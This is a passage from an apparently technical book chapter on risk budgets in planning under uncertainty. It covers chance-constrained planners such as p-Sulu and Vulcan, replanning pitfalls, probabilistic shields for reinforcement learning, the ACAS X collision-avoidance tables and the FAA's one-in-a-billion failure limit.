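The union bound avoids this calculation. The planner gives each step i its own limit d_i, and these limits add up to no more than d, the limit for the whole run. For a single wall, each d_i sets a safety margin, which keeps the planned point far enough away that position error puts the vehicle across the wall with probability at most d_i. The planner adds this margin to the wall and searches for the optimal path that stays outside it.

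This usually wastes little of the limit. Ono and colleagues calculate that a plan using a full 1% budget has a true failure probability of about 0.99% if the steps are independent. The waste is greatest if all the steps fail together. In that case, a budget d divided equally among n steps carries a true risk of only d/n.

### A budget for one narrow passage

The simplest way to divide the failure budget is to give every step the same limit. This is safe but wasteful, because most steps of a typical route don't need their share.

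For example, a robot might have a 1% failure budget for 100 steps and a position error with a standard deviation of 10 cm at every step. On 99 steps, it passes at most one wall and has plenty of room. On the other step, it goes through a gap with 29 cm of clearance on each side, and its chance of touching either side is just under 0.4%.

Splitting the failure budget equally allows each step a 0.01% chance of failure. The robot would then need 39 cm of clearance on each side of the gap, so it has to take another route, however long. In the open, it must plan to stay at least 37.2 cm from any wall.

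If the gap instead gets 0.4% and the other 99 steps share the remaining 0.6%, each of those steps gets about 0.006%. The robot can then take the short cut through the gap, and its margin in the open grows by only 1.2 cm, from 37.2 cm to 38.4 cm. The increase is small because a normal distribution has thin tails, where a little extra distance cuts the risk a great deal.

Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation, and compare it to a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at corners, where doing so saves time, but keeps well away from it on the straights. The planner searches for the path and the allocation together.

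In a simulated test of the idea, a vehicle had ten steps to get past an obstacle, with a 1% limit on the chance of hitting it. Over 100 random positions of the obstacle, plans with equal shares failed 0.022% of the time on average, using about a fiftieth of the permitted risk. Plans with optimised shares failed 0.96% of the time and used about 8% less control effort. Optimising the shares took 55 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal shares. A third method, which estimated the risk from 100 random samples, produced the plans that used the least control effort, but they failed 12.4% of the time.

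### Results on longer trips

The larger tests compare p-Sulu with an older planner, Sulu, which ignores uncertainty. The failure rates come from simulations of the finished plans.

| Test and type of failure | Limit | p-Sulu | Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle course: hitting an obstacle | 10% | 9.53% | 94.1% |
| Same course | 0.1% | 0.0964% | 94.1% |
| Same course | 0.001% | 0.00095% | 94.1% |
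| Three air-taxi flights: entering a no-fly zone | 0.01% | 0.0026–0.0028% | 23–37% |
| Approach to the space station: leaving the safe zone | 0.5% | 0.24% | 92% |
| Same approach: missing a goal | 0.5% | 0.29% | about 100% |

Sulu does so badly because the path that takes the least control effort, a rough measure of fuel use, usually touches the edge of an obstacle, so any disturbance toward the obstacle causes a failure. The air taxi needed 11% to 14% more control effort to avoid this.

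In an indoor test, the planner had to choose between a narrow passage and a longer route around it. With a 10% limit on the chance of failure, it took the passage, at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% limit, it took the longer route, at a cost of 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84, so most of the increase came from switching routes.

The space station test simulated the final 80 minutes of a Japanese cargo craft's approach. p-Sulu saved about 12 kg of propellant compared with a standard approach, but its plan had a 0.29% chance of missing a goal, while the standard approach had less than a one-in-a-million chance of each type of failure. The planner keeps risk within a set limit but gives no weight to reducing it further. A mission controller might well prefer to use the extra propellant for a safer approach.

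The simulations used the same kind of random disturbances that p-Sulu assumes, so they test its calculations more than whether its assumptions are realistic. The limits also apply only at discrete time steps, and on the obstacle course one planned path appears to cut across an obstacle between two steps. For the air taxi, p-Sulu checks the planned position once a minute, and at the model's top speed of 250 metres per second the taxi could travel 15 km between checks. Ono and colleagues point to a method of tightening the constraints that would solve this problem.

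### Limits on cost and limits on probability

Researchers often use a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity below a limit. Ono and colleagues object that this limit doesn't bound the probability of failure.

Suppose an operator limits expected damage to $100 per flight. A drone with a 1% chance of a $10,000 crash meets the limit, and so does one with a 50% chance of a $200 scrape. An operator who wants failures of any kind to be rare therefore can't rely on this limit.

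A constrained MDP can still enforce a chance constraint if the designer chooses the right cost, although the objection holds for costs in general. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) treats failure as the end of the mission and assigns a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure.

A cruder approach drops the limit and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each failure. The resulting problem is easy to solve, but nobody can tell beforehand what risk a given penalty will produce. Ono and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of their random-obstacle problem. With a penalty of 1, the vehicle drove through the obstacle every time. Its chance of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% with a penalty of 10, and from 0.9% to 12% with a penalty of 100, depending on where the obstacle was.

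Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Suppose a survey drone has three possible routes and a 1% limit on failure:

| Route | Value of the survey | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0 | 0 |
| Valley | 4 | 0.9% |
| Canyon | 10 | 2% |

The valley is the best route within the limit. But with a penalty below 500 the drone prefers the canyon, and with a penalty above 500 it prefers the coast. It never chooses the valley. Ayton and Williams give an example with the same structure. (Tossing a coin between the coast and the canyon would beat the valley, with an average value of 5 and a total risk of exactly 1%. Few mission controllers would want to explain that decision after a crash.)

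### What is left after a safe step

An agent that plans the whole flight before take-off can divide the budget once, but an agent that makes new decisions along the way has to know how much of the budget remains.

Let d be the budget for the run and r the risk of the first step. The run fails if the first step fails, or if the first step succeeds and something later fails. If x is the probability of a later failure, given that the first step succeeded, the total risk is

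r + (1 − r) × x.

Setting this to be at most d and solving for x gives

x ≤ (d − r) / (1 − r).

If the robot with the 1% budget starts with the narrow gap, which has a 0.4% risk of failure, and gets through, the risk for the rest of the run can be at most 0.6% / 0.996, or about 0.602%. The budget shrinks even though nothing went wrong, because the 1% limit covers all the runs that might have happened, including those that failed in the gap.

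The remaining budget is 0.602%, slightly more than the 0.6% that plain subtraction gives, because the later risk matters only if the robot gets that far. An engineer can ignore the difference for small budgets, but it matters for large ones. With a budget of 50% and a first step that carries a 40% risk, a robot that survives that step may take a further 16.7% risk, while subtraction would leave only 10%.

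When the first step has several safe outcomes, each can have its own remaining budget. A drone might plan to take more risk if the weather turns out fine and less if it doesn't. The limit holds as long as r plus the average remaining budget, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is at most d.

### Execution risk and the Vulcan algorithm

That freedom makes planning hard. How much risk the drone may take in fine weather depends on what it would do in bad weather, so the planner can't plan for one possible future without considering the others.

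Ayton and Williams use execution risk, the probability that a policy will lead to failure from now on, given everything that has happened so far. It is zero at the end of a safe run. Before that, it equals the next action's immediate risk plus the sum of the execution risks after each safe outcome, each weighted by that outcome's probability. A chance constraint limits the execution risk at the start.

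Their algorithm, Vulcan, replaces this one limit with a test that it can apply to each possible history by itself. Take a sequence of states and actions that stays safe to the end, and multiply together the chances of surviving each action in it. Call the product S. The history's score is

(1 − S) / S,

and a history that ends in failure scores zero. Vulcan accepts a policy only if none of the histories it could produce scores above the limit.

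Dividing by S is easiest to understand when each action has only one safe outcome. The run then survives with probability S, so the average score is S × (1 − S)/S = 1 − S, which is the execution risk. Ayton and Williams prove that the two are also equal when there are many branches. So if no score exceeds 1%, the execution risk can't exceed 1% either.

The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose fine and bad weather are equally likely, and a policy takes a 1.5% risk in fine weather and a 0.3% risk in bad weather. Its total risk is 0.9%, within a 1% limit, but Vulcan rejects the policy because the fine-weather history scores 1.52%.

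In exchange, the search is much faster. One test was a gambling game with three slot machines, each with a small known chance of breaking down and ending the game. A version of Vulcan that searches every history lost at most 3.3% of the best possible reward in games of two to eight plays. At six plays, it ran 600 times faster than an exact method that finds the best policy without random choices. The full algorithm samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At ten plays, it took about five minutes to find policies that earned 1.2% less reward on average than the best one. A rival search method took almost an hour to find the best policy.

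Vulcan also lets the permitted risk rise with the expected reward, which partly addresses the complaint about the cargo craft. Ayton and Williams give the example of a submarine exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. It should approach an obstacle only when the samples there are worth the risk. In a simulation of a similar vehicle with about 35 trillion possible histories, Vulcan produced a policy in three minutes. The vehicle went through a gap between two obstacles when its readings were promising and otherwise turned away.

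In three minutes, Vulcan can examine only a small fraction of those histories. Ayton and Williams acknowledge that if it stops early, its guarantee covers only the part of the future it has explored. In the ten-play game, short searches sometimes overestimated the reward because they hadn't yet found the unlikely histories that broke the limit.

### A fresh budget at every replan

Many robots plan only a few steps ahead, carry out the first step, observe their surroundings and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. If each new plan is held to the same risk limit, the risk over the whole run can still exceed that limit.

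Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show this with a racetrack. A car has to take two sharp curves with at most a 10% chance of crashing. Taking either curve fast carries a 10% risk, and taking it slowly carries none. The first plan is to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which meets the limit. If the car survives the first curve, it plans again with a new 10% allowance and takes the second curve fast as well. Its total risk is

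0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

Every plan met the limit, but the car never carried out the cautious half of the first one. The probability discounter that kept accepting risky jobs made the same mistake. Under the update rule, the car's remaining failure budget after the first curve would be (10% − 10%) / 90% = 0, so it would slow down for the second.

A planner that is allowed a new 1% risk of failure at every replan, and uses it all on the next step, has a 63% chance of failure after 100 replans. Scaling the allowance to the length of each plan doesn't solve the problem. If a run has 1,000 steps and a 1% limit, and each plan covers 20 steps, a proportionate allowance is 0.02% per plan. But if the robot replans after every step and each plan puts its whole allowance on its first step, the robot takes a 0.02% risk a thousand times, for a total of about 18%. Huang and colleagues show that, in general,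 the bound on the accumulated risk can exceed the intended limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in each plan.

The mistake is easy to make even in work meant to limit the risk of a whole mission. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans for a drone that makes several tours from a ground vehicle, which recharges it between tours. The user limits the chance that the drone runs out of energy at any point in the mission, and the original plan stays within that limit. But when the plan is revised, the formula for the remaining budget reserves risk for tours beyond the new plan and deducts nothing for tours already flown. With a 1% limit and two tours, a first tour with a risk of 0.5% would still leave 1% for the second, or about 1.5% in all. Fowler and colleagues state that the limit holds at every replanning, but under this formula it covers only the rest of the mission each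 time, whereas the user asked for a limit on the whole mission.

A short plan can also leave the robot where every continuation is dangerous, even if all 20 of its steps are safe. Ayton and Williams note that receding-horizon methods give no guarantee against this unless they also estimate the risk beyond the horizon.

### A budget that grows with time

Huang and colleagues propose a planner that keeps a running account. The designer specifies an interval risk bound, which requires the probability of a collision within the first T steps to be at most

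ρ + δT.

Here ρ is a fixed allowance and δ is an allowance per step. A designer can set δ to zero to limit the risk of one task, or set ρ to zero and choose δ to limit the rate of accidents.

The account starts with a balance of ρ. At each step, the planner looks for a plan whose estimated risk, including the risk of an emergency stop along the way, is within the balance. It carries out the plan's first action, then subtracts the chance of a collision on the next step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop begun from there. Then it adds δ to the balance. If no plan's risk is within the balance, the vehicle brakes.

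The emergency stop prevents dead ends because the planner has already deducted the risk of stopping from its failure budget. It deducts this risk even when the vehicle doesn't stop, and it uses plain subtraction instead of the slightly more generous survival formula. Both choices err toward caution. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound holds if the vehicle starts with a feasible plan and its predictions are correct. They don't count it as a failure if something hits the vehicle after it has stopped. This is reasonable in a yard full of slow trucks, but would be harder to defend on a motorway.

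They first tested the planner in a simulated truck yard, where another vehicle turns left at a T-junction. They limited the chance of failure to 1% for the whole task and ran 1,000 trials of each method.

| Method | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replanning, cautious predictions | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replanning, optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.87 |
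| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used its whole allowance and had the lowest cost of the three methods that stayed within the limit. But the difference between 1.0% and 1.5% is ten collisions versus fifteen, which could easily be chance. The proof is a better reason to trust the planner than these counts. The racetrack problem did not affect the cautious replanner here because the scene contains only one risky event.

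A second simulation had three vehicles and limited the risk of collision to one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to about one collision per year of operation. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the cautious replanner's. None of the methods had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that would be unsurprising even if the true risk were one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit.

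Finally, they ran the planner on a real heavy truck turning into an aisle, with all the obstacles simulated for safety. The truck stayed within its budget and used most of it at the turn. The planner used ρ = 1 in 100,000 and δ = 1 in a million, and replanned 20 times a second. If it adds δ at every replan, the bound grows by 7.2 percentage points an hour. That is fine for a short demonstration, but a yard that runs trucks all day would need a much smaller δ.

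### Shields for an agent that is still learning

The planners described so far start with a model of their actions' effects. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn those effects by acting, and its early choices are often very bad. One way to protect it is a shield, a program that blocks or replaces dangerous actions.

The original shields block any action that could lead to disaster, however small the chance. Later versions block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that these shields don't limit the total risk of a run. Two actions can each pass the test but together exceed the limit, so a shield has to account for the risks the agent has already taken.

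They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk of a run and leave alone every policy that stays within the limit. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless button and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. One policy presses the fatal button only in the left room, and another presses it only in the right room. Each has a 50% risk, which is within the limit. A shield that leaves both policies alone must allow the fatal button in each room. It therefore also allows a policy that presses the fatal button in both rooms, which is certain to fail.

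*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making the agent declare how it will divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. The method first computes, for every state, an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. For an unsafe state, this estimate is 1.

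Next, they add a number to the state, the safety level q, which is the risk the agent may still run. It starts at the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a safety level to each state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No state gets a level below its minimum risk.

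The first condition stops the agent from creating extra budget, and the second stops it from entering a state with less budget than it needs to get out. In the rooms example, the agent can assign 100% to the left room and zero to the right, or the reverse, but not 100% to both.

The survival formula is a special case of these conditions. If an action leads to an unsafe state with probability r and otherwise to a single safe state, the unsafe state has a level of 1, so the first condition becomes r + (1 − r) × q′ ≤ q, where q′ is the safe state's new level. The largest permitted q′ is (q − r)/(1 − r).

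Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys these rules, and chooses its actions based on the current state and safety level, keeps the total risk within the limit. This applies even to an untrained policy, so the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. They also prove that as the estimates of minimum risk approach the true values, the performance of the best policy under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy.

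They tested the shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a media-streaming problem, four grid worlds with bombs or lava, and a version of Pacman. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5% per episode. The shielded agent stayed within them throughout training, and in the grid worlds it earned nearly the maximum reward. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that learn to respect a constraint, also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned good rewards in every test. The shielded agent learned more slowly than ordinary PPO, especially where the direct route led through lava and the agent had to find a bridge.

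The limit covers one episode, but training takes many. The Pacman agent trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 1,000, so it played at least 500 games. If every game carries the full 1% risk that the limit allows, the agent will be captured five times on average over 500 games, with a 99% chance of at least one capture. These captures don't matter in Pacman, but an engineer training a real robot would have to set the limit for each episode low enough to keep the total risk over all of training acceptable.

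The shield also requires the designer to know every transition probability that affects safety, but not the rewards. For Pacman, the researchers could leave out the coins and model only the agent and the ghost, which still gave more than 100,000 states. Later work tries to relax this requirement. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic, and its theoretical results mainly concern deterministic worlds. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates. The agent therefore has to rely on an unreliable shield while it gathers the data to improve it.

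## Aircraft collision warnings under uncertain tracking

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb or descend. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and it mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. That leaves little time to search for a plan, which is what p-Sulu and Vulcan do, so ACAS X, the newest family of these systems, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed in advance. The designers treat each encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the system has only noisy measurements of the other aircraft.

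Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Jets now fly more than 75 million hours a year, so this is roughly one collision every nine years. American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one collision per 4 million hours, partly because few of these aircraft carry collision avoidance systems.

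### The older system, TCAS

Most airliners still use TCAS, which became widespread in the mid-1990s. It extends the path of each aircraft in a straight line and checks how soon and how closely the two will pass. If both figures are small enough, it calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest climb or descent instruction that leaves enough room. Many other rules deal with poor data and unusual encounters.

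In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction and descended too. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had recognised that both were descending and told the second crew to climb instead. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. The latest version of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

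### Computing the table

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began publishing the new approach in reports for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010). One co-author, Leslie Kaelbling, had also co-written the POMDP paper that used the example of four squares in a row.

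The airliner version describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the system's last advisory. Reducing all the horizontal motion to a single time keeps the table manageable, though it can still have as many as 10 million states. The system can either give no advisory or issue one such as "level off" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".

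In the model, the other aircraft's climb rate varies at random, as does the time the pilot takes to respond to an advisory. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. For each state s and action a, it calculates

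Q(s, a) = immediate cost + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′,

where V(s′) is the lowest cost available in s′, already known from the previous calculation. For example, let a near collision cost 10,000 and an advisory cost 10. In some state shortly before the aircraft pass, the other aircraft is slightly below. Without an advisory, the chance of a near collision is 1%, so the expected cost is 100. A climb reduces the chance to 0.05%, for a cost of 5 + 10 = 15. A descent raises it to 5%, for a cost of 510. The table stores all three figures, and the lowest, 15, becomes V for this state when the computer moves back to the previous second.

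This calculation covers every possible course of the encounter without listing each one. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

The results surprised some engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes recommends waiting, because random changes in their paths may soon put one clearly above the other. An immediate advisory could send the pilot the wrong way and require a reversal. In a simplified version where pilots always need five seconds to respond, the table recommends no advisory in the last five seconds, even if a collision is imminent, because the advisory would add a penalty without preventing the collision.

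### Averaging over the belief

The table assumes that the system knows the state exactly. In flight, the transponder on the other aircraft reports its altitude in rounded steps, and the system can only estimate its direction roughly. ACAS X therefore keeps a belief, in the form of a set of possible states with weights, and updates it every second. For each action, it averages the costs in the table using these weights:

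Q(b, a) = the sum over all states s of b(s) × Q(s, a),

where b(s) is the probability that the belief b gives to state s. It then chooses the action with the lowest average cost. This method is called QMDP.

If the other aircraft could also be slightly above, with the costs of climbing and descending swapped, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Cost if it is below | Cost if it is above | Average at 90% below | Average at 50% below |
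|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 15 | 510 | 64.5 | 262.5 |
| Descend | 510 | 15 | 460.5 | 262.5 |
| No advisory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The system advises the pilot to climb only if the probability that the other aircraft is below exceeds about 83%. A system that used only its single best estimate, as TCAS does, would advise climbing at 51%.

Averaging doesn't remove the dilution problem that satellite operators face, so poor tracking can still make doing nothing look like the better choice. But aircraft tracking gets a new measurement every second as the aircraft approach, so an uncertain estimate has some time to improve.

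### The value of looking again

QMDP ignores the value of gathering information. The table gives the cost of an action assuming the system will know the state exactly from then on, so an action gets no credit for reducing uncertainty about the state.

To continue the example, suppose it is one second earlier and waiting does no harm. Waiting costs 15 in both columns, because a system with the other aircraft's true position would give the right advisory a second later. Suppose the system could also send an extra radio query, at a cost of 1, to find out whether the other aircraft is above or below. This option costs 16 in both columns, so with a belief of 50%, QMDP waits. If no better measurement arrives, the belief is still 50% a second later, and the best remaining option costs 100. Sending the query would have cost 16 in total.

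The same assumption can make QMDP too willing to wait, since it counts on an answer that may not come.

This is probably a reasonable simplification for aircraft, because measurements keep arriving whatever the pilot does. The surveillance equipment mainly determines how often they arrive. TCAS, for instance, queries another aircraft every five seconds or every second, depending on the threat. It can't query constantly because air traffic control uses the same radio frequencies. QMDP would be a worse choice for an agent that has to take extra actions to get information.

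### Simulating rare encounters

The main evidence about the safety of such a system comes from simulation, since nobody can measure it by waiting for collisions. The developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. These flights were useful for finding faults and checking the simulator, but there were far too few to estimate a rare risk.

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model that engineers built from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, preserving relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The other part generates their movements from one moment to the next. A computer can use the model to produce millions of encounters that resemble real ones.

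Even millions may not be enough. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, a simulator needs about 100 billion encounters to see 100 of them, which would give an estimate accurate to within about 10%. Importance sampling gets around this by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If q(x) is the probability of generating encounter x in the simulation and p(x) is its probability under the encounter model, each near collision counts as

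p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. Suppose that all near collisions come from one type of encounter, which makes up a millionth of the total, and that one in 1,000 of these ends in a near collision. An engineer can simulate 100,000 encounters of this type alone. About 100 will end in near collisions, and each counts as a millionth. The estimate is 100 × (1/1,000,000) / 100,000, or one in a billion, from a millionth of the work.

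The correction works only for dangers that the simulation can generate. If near collisions also happen in encounters that the engineer left out, the estimate will be too low, however many simulations the computer runs. The same limit applies to two methods that Katz and colleagues describe: the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds, and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system can fail.

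Engineers summarise the results as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

A ratio of 5% means the system prevents 19 out of 20 near collisions, after subtracting any it causes. The ratio depends heavily on what the simulation assumes. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier studies found that TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft had it, and about 62 if both had it and their pilots followed its advice. Those factors correspond to ratios of 12.5% and 1.6%.

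### ACAS X compared with TCAS

The fullest published comparison is by Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*. They measured safety by running both systems on the same millions of simulated encounters, and measured alerts using recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters around busy American airports.

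| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48% instead of 3.60%, a 59% reduction |
| Near collisions caused by the system | 50% fewer |
| Near collisions the system failed to prevent | 66% fewer |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Instructions to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories strengthened later | 6% more |

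(The paper gives the reduction in all alerts as 50% in one place and 59% in others.)

Most TCAS alerts are unnecessary. More than 80% occur during normal operations, and about half come from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically in clear weather. ACAS X gave 67% fewer alerts in these encounters. That figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the recordings come from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, which makes them a poor test of how often ACAS X would give an alert when TCAS would not.

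These results took fifteen months and nine versions of the table. The first version was already safer than TCAS, but it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal, made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, and added a penalty for advice that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing. The final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

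Airlines have been slow to get the new system. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications under the old TCAS standard in March 2022. An undated FAA presentation lists no certifications under the new standard, but it may be out of date, because the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on airliners when their electronics are due for renewal. FlightGlobal reported that a European rule that took effect in March 2025 lets airliners carry either system.

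Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the accident. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that ACAS X would have given the helicopter's pilots a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact, according to The Air Current. The board's final report recommended that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory, The Air Current reported. Versions under development include ACAS Xr, for helicopters. FAA standards that took effect in February 2026 include radar requirements to support ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace.

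### What a penalty leaves open

The penalties in the table set a threshold for each decision. If the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an advisory, then, ignoring later penalties, the system gives the advisory only if it would reduce the chance of a near collision by more than one in 1,000. This threshold is more sensible than a plain cut-off because it weighs the advisory's benefit against its penalty. But it doesn't limit the total number of near collisions. If the system gave no advisory in a million encounters a year, and an advisory would have removed a one-in-2,000 risk in each, the missing advisories would lead to about 500 near collisions a year.

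Raising the penalty for a near collision to 100,000 would lower the threshold to one in 10,000, so the system would give an advisory in all those encounters. Pilots would then hear many more warnings about aircraft that would have missed them anyway. Designers worry that frequent false alarms distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system, which would make the real warnings less useful.

An infinite cost works for second reversals because the system can always avoid them. If near collisions also had an infinite cost, every action would have an infinite expected cost, because every action leaves some chance of a near collision, and the table could not rank the actions. A chance-constrained POMDP avoids this problem by setting an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

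When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X scores each action against each aircraft separately and judges the action by its worst score, so here too it does not add up the risks. Suppose climbing carries a 1% risk of a near collision with each of three aircraft, while descending carries a 2% risk with one aircraft and none with the others. If the two actions are otherwise equal, ACAS X compares 1% with 2% and climbs, even though the total risk of climbing could be as high as 3%. This rarely matters, since most encounters involve only one other aircraft.

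The designers of ACAS X had no overall limit to meet. They required it to do at least as well as TCAS and adjusted the penalties until the simulations were satisfactory. A lower risk ratio makes each encounter safer, but if dangerous encounters became 2.4 times as common, near collisions would be as frequent with ACAS X as they were with TCAS.

To get a total, a regulator also has to know how often dangerous encounters occur. If aircraft without any avoidance system would have λ near collisions per flight hour, the system has a risk ratio r, and a share c of near collisions end in an actual collision, then

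collisions per flight hour = λ × r × c.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that c is below 10%. If c is 10% and r is 1.48%, air traffic control and flight planning would have to hold λ below about one per 1.5 million hours to keep collisions below one per billion flight hours.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators do work down from a total when they set limits for equipment failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aeroplanes, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A failure condition is a state such as the loss of all flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

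The figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% resulted from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking the sum of every hazard against this limit proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally:

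(1/1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This is a failure budget with equal shares. By the union bound, the limit on the total holds whether or not the failure conditions are independent, provided there are no more than 100 of them. An aircraft with 500 conditions, each at its limit, could reach five times the intended total. The current guidance also counts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, so even 100 conditions could add up to three times the intended total.

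A budget per flight hour still allows more failures as fleets fly more. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aeroplanes of one type and each flies 60,000 hours. A failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in the fleet, which fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody expects in the life of the type. But with 100 independent conditions at the limit, the fleet would average six catastrophic failures and have a more than 99% chance of at least one.

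The FAA states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed to these figures and other design rules have remained acceptably safe in service.

One of those rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one component can fail during a flight, however improbable the failure seems. Parfit's nuclear engineers would dismiss such a failure, but aircraft designers can do so only in rare cases, such as when the failure is so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. A catastrophe therefore normally requires at least two failures, and calculating its probability usually relies on those failures being independent.

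For instance, if two hydraulic systems fail independently, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 9 in 10 billion, just within the limit. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first system comes from a fire that also destroys the second, the chance of losing both is at least 3 in 100 million, or 30 times the limit. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, burst tyres, maintenance errors and equipment installed too close together, before multiplying the probabilities.

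## A robot that cannot see its hazards

A collision warning system gets new measurements every second, whatever the pilot does, but a robot on the ground may find out that a floor is weak only by driving onto it or by stopping to inspect it first. A planner for such a robot has to account for what the robot will learn as well as what it will do, and keep the total risk within a limit even though the robot never sees the hazard directly.

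### Learning from safe crossings

Suppose a robot repeatedly delivers parts across a bridge. There is a 1% chance that the bridge has a permanent fault. A faulty bridge collapses on 10% of crossings and a sound one never does, so the first crossing has a 0.1% risk of collapse.

As with the footbridge, each safe crossing is evidence that the bridge is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after n safe crossings is

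0.01 × 0.9^n / (0.01 × 0.9^n + 0.99).

After 20 safe crossings, the probability that the bridge is faulty is about 0.12%, and the next crossing carries about an eighth of the first crossing's risk. The total risk never exceeds 1%, because the robot can only be lost if the bridge was faulty from the start. If each crossing instead carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the total would reach 63% after 1,000 crossings.

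If 1,000 robots each cross their own bridge 20 times, and about ten of the bridges are faulty, about nine of the faulty bridges will collapse, leaving about one among the 991 still standing. No bridge has become stronger, but the surviving robots can be confident because most of the faulty bridges have already collapsed.

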